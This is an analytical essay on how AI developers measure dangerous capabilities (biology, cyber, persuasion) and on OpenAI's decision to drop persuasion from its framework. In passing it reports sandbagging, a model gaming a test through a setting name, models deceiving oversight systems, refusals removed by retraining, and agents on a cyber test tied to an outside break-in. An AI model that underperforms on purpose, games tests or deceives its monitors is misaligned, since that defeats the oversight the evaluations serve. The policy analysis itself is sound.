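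Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required the protections. Its policy at the time required them for a model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic therefore added the protections because its testing was inconclusive, and reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

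OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss such gradual gains, in persuasion as well as biology.

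OpenAI's evidence was mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI later also said it was acting without definitive evidence when it treated its GPT-5 thinking model as High.

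The trial by Hong and colleagues included Claude Opus 4 and, for its last two weeks, GPT-5. Its results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision and did not show whether the precaution had been necessary, because the trial could not rule out a large benefit to novices.

### The tests behind the biology threshold

OpenAI relies on question sets for routine decisions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them as benign proxies, which ask about ordinary laboratory problems instead of weapons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the four tests OpenAI uses for the High threshold. OpenAI based each pass mark on how well human experts did.

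| Test | What the model has to do | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Identify every true statement about a laboratory problem | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix mistakes in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that few people outside the field have | 80% | 63% | 90% |
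| TroubleshootingBench | Fix mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests if refusals count as successes. As a precaution, OpenAI again treated the model as High, and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It is considering retiring two of the tests because models may already be scoring as high as they can on them.

The results depend on some of the same choices that make persuasion tests hard to interpret. Astra passed the test of tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes, whereas Dementaviciute and colleagues scored them as zero in their main comparison of persuasion tests. Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but the limit is useful only if the model answers most of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so this method would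 give it a perfect score whatever its skill.

The choice of human baseline matters too. For tacit knowledge, OpenAI set the pass mark at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. For the other three tests, it used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. According to the system card for ChatGPT agent, the 80th-percentile standard would lower the pass mark for tacit knowledge to 63%, which every model that OpenAI tested in July 2025 exceeded. In persuasion trials, the "human level" similarly depends on whether the baseline is an ordinary person or a coached debater.

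OpenAI is even less certain about its tests for the Critical level in biology, which covers help with new kinds of biological threat. It says setting a pass mark is "difficult" for three of the four current tests, and it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to choose one. Astra passed none of the tests. OpenAI also retired an older test after some intermediate versions of the model worked out part of the answer from the name of a setting in the test software. Even a test with a definite right answer can therefore measure something other than the ability it is meant to measure.

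### Cyber tests and the decision on Astra

Cyber tests have clearer results. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, which a computer can check. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times for ChatGPT agent and calculated how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. It also ran 30 trials on a simulated company network for each level of assistance. The tests needed no human subjects, and OpenAI could reset the network and start again.

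In July 2025, no model got very far into OpenAI's simulated online shop without help. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating a model as High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, with testing still under way, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra because of strong results in preliminary tests and expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

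"Cannot rule out" therefore described the evidence, and OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. Under its framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use in which the model could act on its own.

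On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

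Experts then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions at first.

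OpenAI still had to use judgement, because one of the two definitions of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system. But the model had carried out the dangerous act itself, on real software, so OpenAI had to infer much less than people testing for biology or persuasion risks do.

Public cyber challenges can leak into training data. OpenAI's updated set of challenges in 2025 was so much harder that scores fell by roughly 30 to 50% and could not be compared directly with older results. The tests can also harm outsiders, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test.

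### The three risks compared on five points

| | Biology | Cyberattacks | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers observe success? | Yes for answers and laboratory tasks, but not for a weapon | Yes, the attack works or it doesn't | Yes for opinions, signatures and small payments, but rarely for votes or large losses |
| Can they repeat the test? | Question sets at will, laboratory trials only over months | At will | Simulated conversations at will, human trials with new participants each time |
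| Does it need human subjects? | Only to measure how much novices gain | No, though experts help with the hardest tests | Yes, because simulated people are a poor substitute |
| How far is the proxy from the harm? | Far, since the tests use harmless materials and leave out several steps | Close, since the model can attack real software | Far, since a small donation or change of opinion stands in for fraud or a stolen election |
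| How fast does the harm come? | Slow to prepare, fast after a release | Hours or days | Often months, though a single fraud can take an afternoon |

Cybersecurity is the best-measured category on almost every point. It is a special case, because a computer system responds to an attack in a test much as it would outside one. If a risk had to be measured as well as cybersecurity to count in release decisions, biology would be excluded as well as persuasion.

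OpenAI requires a tracked risk to have tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The biology trial makes it doubtful that OpenAI's question sets meet a strict version of that requirement, because the models did well on biology benchmarks but the novices who used them did not complete the core tasks significantly more often. If "closely" allows for a gap that large between a test and the harm, the gap between a ten-minute conversation and a fraud is not obviously too large, though it may be harder to estimate.

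Low scores on biology and cyber tests are reassuring, provided the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. The table doesn't show this advantage. Wallace and colleagues point out that a poor result on a simulated network is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to reach the High level, though a good result doesn't guarantee that it has reached it. This is because the simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's. Similarly, a model that can't find mistakes in a written laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through one.

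A low score in a persuasion trial isn't as reassuring, because nobody knows whether volunteers are easier or harder to persuade than real targets. The model could be a poor persuader, or the test could have been harder than real life.

Harm from persuasion is also harder to measure because it happens slowly. An expert can watch Astra take over a computer in a single test, but persuasion may take a year of conversations, which is too long for a developer to observe before releasing a model.

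In other respects, persuasion is easier to measure. Researchers can recruit large numbers of the people a persuader would target and observe them while the model talks to them. The Science trials had about 500 times as many participants as the biology trial. The trials with elite debaters showed clearly that the AI was more persuasive, while the biology trial could not show whether AI helped or hindered. Persuasion researchers can also change a model's instructions and see the effect within days, whereas Hong and colleagues would have needed another eight weeks in the laboratory to do the same.

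In biology, the main uncertainty is whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Few people doubt that releasing the pathogen could kill thousands. In persuasion, researchers have already shown that models influence people, and the main uncertainty is whether those effects would add up to severe harm. A larger laboratory trial would therefore reduce the main uncertainty in biology but not in persuasion.

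## Whether poor measurement justifies dropping the risk or more caution

A larger persuasion trial would not show whether the effects add up to severe harm, so a developer has to decide how to handle the risk without knowing this. Supporters of OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion think a threshold built on bad tests does more harm than good, while critics think a company should be more careful about a risk it can't measure.

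### When a bad test is worse than none

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that really have reached the threshold, and recall is the share of models at the threshold that the test flags. A test with low recall passes dangerous models, which the company then releases with a reassuring result it can show to customers and regulators. A test with low precision delays harmless models. The delay is arbitrary if nobody knows how the score relates to severe harm, since a different game or a stronger set of flashcards might have cleared the same model.

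The anonymous safety researcher who defended OpenAI to Goldman and Kahn added that persuasion is a vaguer risk than weapons or cyberattacks, with a more even mix of good and harmful uses. The same skill can be used to sell a fraud or to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, so a high score on a general persuasion test is not necessarily bad. But defenders also use cyber skills to find and fix security holes, and OpenAI still has thresholds for those skills.

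Whether a test gives false assurance depends on how the company interprets a pass. The company can announce beforehand that a pass means only that one test found no problem, and keep its other safeguards whatever the score. Staff would still feel pressure to treat a pass as clearance to release the model, especially if a rival were about to release one.

Arbitrary delay is easier to prevent. A high score on one of OpenAI's automated tests does not block a model's release, because the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research before it decides. For persuasion, that research could be a fairly cheap trial with human participants.

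A company that stops testing can also be falsely reassured. For release decisions, having no test has the same effect as having one that passes every model and so catches no dangerous ones (a recall of zero). A poor test that catches some dangerous models is better, unless the company becomes careless enough about models that pass to cancel out the gain.

### Harm that builds up slowly

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds that only one of OpenAI's five criteria technically explains dropping persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adapted its criteria partly from Meta's framework, and thezvi had attacked this one when Meta proposed it. He still thinks it makes some sense, because a framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start.

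The evidence on retention supports this argument. After five to ten months, only 14% of the AI's effect on participants' policy opinions remained, so a propagandist would have to keep talking to people, which gives a company time to find the accounts and close them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues about weapons and cyberattacks that a company running a model on its own servers can withdraw it after clear misuse, and that small cases will probably come to light before large ones. This applies at least as well to fraud, where the first victims would complain to their banks.

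This argument applies less well to politics, because voters whose opinions have drifted have nothing to complain about. A chatbot could also shift its daily users by several points over time without moving them enough on any one day for a trial to detect. Slow harm leaves time to react only if someone is measuring it, so the argument only postpones the measurement problem. Some steps are also irreversible, even when the harm builds slowly. An election result stands after polling day, and a company can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

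Thezvi makes a more radical objection. Even if the harm is slow and in theory reversible, people may not want to undo it, because a persuasive enough model will have convinced them that there is none. Someone who talked to a model at OpenAI's old Critical level could come away believing that it was nowhere near Critical, and the model might convince other AI systems of the same thing.

The objection depends on a much stronger persuader than researchers have measured. In the trials with debaters, frontier models moved opinions by 12.9 points, but most of that shift faded, and the trials used policies on which participants had little reason to defend their views. Thezvi thinks the problem begins well below the Critical level, but he doesn't specify where. A weaker version of the objection is plausible at current levels of ability. For example, a fraud victim who trusts the caller may ignore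 her own bank's warning for long enough to lose the money.

Google cites the slowness of the harm only to argue against very costly protection of the model's weights from theft. For manipulation, it recommends security level 2+, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to a basic standard.

Google recommends the same security level for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so this is not unusually lenient. It reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Slowness doesn't affect the release rule, so a model that reached the manipulation level would still need a safety case. Google's reasoning therefore supports lighter protection against theft, but not dropping the threshold.

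### Remedies outside the company

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. One company's restraint may achieve little if a small open model can be made about as persuasive as a commercial one, as the reply-picking experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggested. Google makes a similar point about its whole framework, writing that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A society-wide measure, such as a rule that makes banks delay suspicious transfers, protects customers whichever model the fraudster uses.

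Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, gave Goldman and Kahn a neutral reading of the change. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its usage policies, but was unsure how this would work in politics.

Thezvi agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He thinks no society-wide measure could cope with a model that can persuade almost anyone to act against their interests, even with advance warning. He thinks the same of models at the High level, and would leave only the milder problems to others.

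The remedies that OpenAI mentioned are also narrow. Its work with industry and state lawmakers is on content provenance, which helps people find out where a picture or recording came from. That is useful against a forged video of a politician but does little about a chatbot that people know is a chatbot. Voters in the election trials changed their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

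Banks and election authorities also need warning if a new model is far better at deceiving people, and its developer can find out before anyone else. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. A threshold could therefore help society prepare even where withholding one company's model would achieve little.

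OpenAI gives another reason in a footnote explaining why it set such a high bar for severe harm. It wants to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers lesser harms. Attention is limited at a company that has had to pause work over Astra's cyber abilities. But the trials need few resources by comparison, and Google has run them alongside its tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

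### Treating the unknown as dangerous

The critics argue that a risk is not small just because a company knows little about it. Thezvi writes that companies need to track risks long before they become problems. He worries that OpenAI's approach puts off dealing with abilities that are not yet dangerous until it is too late.

Others objected to the timing. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" for persuasion when the company stopped evaluating that risk. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were approaching them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media,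 wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue.

None of them offered evidence of a motive. OpenAI says the "low" and "medium" ratings had no operational role in its work, and the old rules allowed the release of a "medium" model anyway. Still, the next rating up would have required the company to act, and by ending the ratings when it did, OpenAI gave up the chance to see its models approach that level.

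Ignorance can't always justify more caution, because no company can rule out every danger. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had thought of yet, and the second version dropped it. Thezvi regrets the change, while the LessWrong post welcomes it on the grounds that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. If a category doesn't describe a harm, staff can't use it to decide what to test or which safeguard to build.

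Caution is easier to justify for persuasion than for an unnamed risk, because researchers can describe the harm and have measured models' ability to persuade. Only the link between that ability and the harm is uncertain. Developers such as OpenAI have also taken precautions over biology and cybersecurity without definitive evidence, though they had a clearer account of how a single misuse in those areas could cause severe harm.

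Critics also argue that wrongly releasing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. The first could cause a catastrophe, while the second loses the company some money and annoys some users. That is convincing when the danger is a pathogen that could kill thousands. For persuasion, the harm might be a stolen election or a somewhat more effective sales pitch. Safeguards also have drawbacks, since a model that declines to argue for anything would be less useful to a health campaign, a student preparing for a debate or someone who wants to test his own beliefs. The harms may well be unequal, but the case for more caution depends on how unequal they are, and the critics give no figures.

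### The motive to build better tests

If a risk counts only when a company can measure it, a company that never develops a good test never has to act on it. A rule that requires safeguards until there is good evidence of safety gives the company a reason to fund research, because that evidence would let it stop paying for the safeguards. Thezvi's complaint that persuasion isn't even a research category is partly about these incentives.

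Google's experience fits the argument. It announced new evaluations together with its threshold and published its nine studies within the following year. But one company is weak evidence, and Google may instead have adopted a threshold because its researchers were already working on manipulation.

OpenAI says in its framework that it will continue to study its models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being, and it ran the four-week study with MIT. Researchers outside the companies ran the largest trials, and they don't need a corporate threshold to motivate them. But they can usually test only released models, so their results come after the release decision they might have informed.

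### A decision with an unreliable test

A numerical example can show when a poor test is worth using. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerously persuasive. Its test fails 60% of dangerous models and passes 80% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, with these results:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
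|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| Pass | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |

This is a bad test by OpenAI's standards. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 25%, so three out of four alarms are false. A pass lowers the estimated risk by only about half.

Now suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit, which could be $1 million or $1 billion, and that they prevent a loss of L units if the model is dangerous. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, the safeguards are worth their cost when:

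p × L > 1, or L > 1/p

Without a test, p is 10% and the developer should apply safeguards if L is more than 10. A failed test raises p to 25% and lowers that threshold to 4, while a pass lowers p to 5.3% and raises the threshold to 19. The test therefore changes the decision only if L is between 4 and 19. The developer should release the model without safeguards if L is below 4, even if the model fails, and apply them if L is above 19, even if it passes.

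The next table gives the average cost per model, counting both safeguards and losses, under three policies.

| Loss L | Never apply safeguards | Always apply them | Apply them only after a fail | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.32 | Never |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.52 | Follow the test |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.64 | Follow the test |
| 15 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.84 | Follow the test |
| 30 | 3.00 | 1 | 1.44 | Always |

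At L = 10, following this bad test leads to 36% less total loss than either ignoring the risk or always applying safeguards. At L = 30, following it leads to 44% more loss than always applying safeguards, because it clears 40 of the 100 dangerous models. Defenders of OpenAI's decision worry about this false assurance, and applying safeguards whatever the score would avoid it. At L = 2, following the test leads to more loss than never applying safeguards because of the false alarms, so it is better to remove the threshold.

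A better test widens the middle range of L, where the result can change the decision. For a test that fails 90% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones, that range runs from 1.5 to 86.5. A test that fails 60% of both dangerous and safe models is worthless, because the chance of danger stays at 10% whatever the result. The developer should then still apply safeguards if L is more than 10, so poor measurement alone does not settle whether to drop the risk or be more careful.

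The other inputs matter more. Suppose two developers agree that L is 10 and use the same test with the 60% and 80% figures. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. A failed test raises this to 2.9%, where safeguards are worth applying only if L is above 34, so she releases the model without them whatever the result. The second starts at 30%. A pass lowers this to 17.6%, where safeguards are worth applying if L is above 5.7, so he applies them whatever the result. Thezvi and the OpenAI staff who wrote the framework may differ in this way. If so, a better test could eventually lead them to the same decision, but the present ones would not.

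A persuasion trial doesn't estimate L. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and are meant to prevent $200 billion of fraud. If a dangerously persuasive model has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to that fraud, the expected loss is $2 billion, or 20 times the cost of the safeguards. L is then 20, and the developer should always apply them. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, L is 2 and the developer should never apply them. That chance depends on reach, other people's defences and what fraudsters can already do, and a ten-minute conversation doesn't measure any of these.

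Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced when Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity has a computing overhead of about 20%. Safeguards may also fail. If they prevent only half of the loss, the range in which the test matters rises from 4–19 to 8–38. A rule against persuading people may be especially likely to fail, since cheap retraining removed most of GPT-4o's refusals on the most harmful topics.

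### Research categories and cautious scoring

A developer has more choices than the two in the example. The mildest is to keep studying the risk without letting it affect a release. OpenAI does this with its Research Categories, promising to develop threat models for each one, work on rigorous tests, and summarize its findings publicly where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group receives regular reviews and decides whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change in the company's practice.

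OpenAI's Research Categories would suit a risk whose main uncertainty is the link between a measured ability and a severe harm. OpenAI did not place persuasion among them, although two of them touch on manipulation. Long-range Autonomy includes successful social engineering, and Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving the systems that oversee a model. Both concern what a model might do on its own initiative or over a long task. Neither covers a person who uses a model to win over voters.

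Placing a risk in a research category is a weak commitment. The LessWrong post points out that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure the abilities in these categories, and that its promise to publish test results covers only the tracked categories. A company could also leave a risk in a research category for years. Even so, if OpenAI had placed persuasion there, it would have had to explain at each review why it hadn't moved.

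Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is another Research Category, and OpenAI's rule for it would also help with persuasion tests. Under this rule, staff should either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or use a "conservative upper bound" based on the results in which it did not hold back. A model that declines to deceive people because of its safety training also scores below its full ability, though for a different reason.

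GPT-5.6 Sol's results on False Claim show how much difference the rule can make. The model cooperated in 36% of its paragraphs, and the simulated reader accepted 91% of those. Its overall success rate was therefore about 33% if the other paragraphs convinced nobody. A cautious tester would use 91%, assuming a determined user could get the model to cooperate every time, but that is too high if the model supported only the easier claims.

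The rule is less helpful when a model always refuses, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with MakeMeSay, because there are no results to base an upper bound on. The tester would have to use a figure from another task, such as open argument, or ask the company for a version without safety training.

### An exploratory threshold

Google calls its manipulation level exploratory, which lets it apply a threshold while admitting that the threshold may be wrong. It warns that the level and its method of assessment may change substantially. Until they do, the level has the same place in the release procedure as the others, and Google has to test each major new model against it.

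The label also makes it easier for Google to change a threshold when a model gets close to it. Google already allows itself to raise an alert threshold if a model remains far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too sensitive, but it could also excuse a convenient change. Outsiders could judge which had happened if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. A summary from the company may not be enough, since thezvi found OpenAI's own list of changes to its framework incomplete and warns readers not to rely on it.

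An exploratory threshold also needs a margin for error. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what users may get out of a model. The LessWrong post argues that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which a company can estimate by adding a safety buffer for better methods and later improvements. It suggests that a company unwilling to delay a release should rely on such a buffer instead of rushing all its tests before launch. That would suit persuasion, because a follow-up to measure how much of the effect lasts takes months. Google, for instance, could clear a model after a short trial only if the effect was small enough to be acceptable even if 90% of it lasted, then revise the limit after the follow-up.

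### Releasing a model to fewer people

A company can also release a model in a way that limits how many people a misuser could reach. In February 2025, OpenAI offered its deep research system in ChatGPT but kept the model out of its API, the service that lets other companies' software use a model directly. The model had won the largest share of the money in MakeMePay, and OpenAI was reconsidering how it tested persuasion at the time. However, it is uncertain whether persuasion was why OpenAI limited the release, since a company can have commercial or technical reasons for keeping a product out of its API.

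Keeping a model out of the API makes sense as a precaution, whatever OpenAI's reason was. Through an API, one person can run thousands of conversations at once under invented names. In a chat window, that person has to copy each message by hand or automate the web page, which the company can look for. The restriction cuts the model's reach, the most uncertain factor in the election example, but doesn't make it less persuasive. If reach fell from 10% of voters to 1%, the 1,600 changed votes would fall to 160.

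The drawback is that honest developers can't build on the model, and the restriction doesn't prevent harm in the chat window. A lonely user who talks to the chatbot every day is just as exposed, and a con artist who targets one wealthy victim at a time can use the chat window instead of an API.

The decision example can include a partial measure like this. Suppose a limited release costs 0.2 units and halves the loss, while full safeguards cost 1 and prevent all of it. After a pass, the limited release is the best choice if L is between 7.6 and about 30. After a fail, it is the best choice if L is between 1.6 and 6.4, and full safeguards are better above that. A developer unsure whether L is 8 or 25 could therefore choose a limited release for a model that passed, then widen access later if monitoring found little misuse.

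### What the EU Code requires when evidence is weak

European rules leave companies less choice about whether to assess manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning society-wide risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof.

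Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary. But the final text of July 2025 lists "specified" risks that every signatory must assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

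The signatory first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, then estimates the harm's probability and severity. The Code allows this estimate to be qualitative, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, so a signatory can't excuse itself on the grounds that the risk can't be quantified.

Next, the company has to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. If tiers are unsuitable, a company may use different criteria, except for the four specified risks. OpenAI's second criterion excludes a risk from its framework if nobody can measure it properly, whereas the Code requires a signatory to find a measure.

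This could force companies to adopt the bad tests that OpenAI's defenders warn about. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can. It must also allow for later improvements to the model and for people getting around the safeguards.

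Suppose a company sets its tier at an average shift of 15 points in a short trial. In the Science trials, the best combination of model and instructions had an estimated effect about 1.7 times the average. If the company tested its model with ordinary instructions, it would therefore have to divide 15 by 1.7 and act at about 9 points. The less it knows about how much more persuasive users can make the model, the larger the margin it needs and the earlier it has to act. Better tests would let it use a smaller margin, which gives it a motive to measure. Critics say OpenAI's approach removes that motive.

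A signatory may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. It can withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For example, it can give access to vetted users first, widen access as monitoring results come in, and not publish the weights at the start. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The only consequence it states is that companies should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks, which is a modest demand. The safety margin is a stronger one.

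The main weakness is that each company writes its own tiers. It must justify them, but it could still set the manipulation tier so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, just as a developer in the election example could assume a reach so low that no model could fail. Much then depends on the AI Office, the European Commission body that receives the companies' frameworks and model reports. These reports must explain the assumptions about how people will use the model, compare scores with human baselines where possible, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. They must also describe the conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. For persuasion, an obvious example would be a follow-up that found 80% retention instead of 14%.

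OpenAI and Google both signed the Code in 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest public example of how a signatory treats manipulation, and the parts of its manipulation chapter closely match the steps in the Code.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI meets the same requirement. Its public framework has no tiers for manipulation, so that document alone would not satisfy the Code. OpenAI may have written separate tiers for the AI Office, which is entitled to an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework and could add manipulation tiers to the public version.
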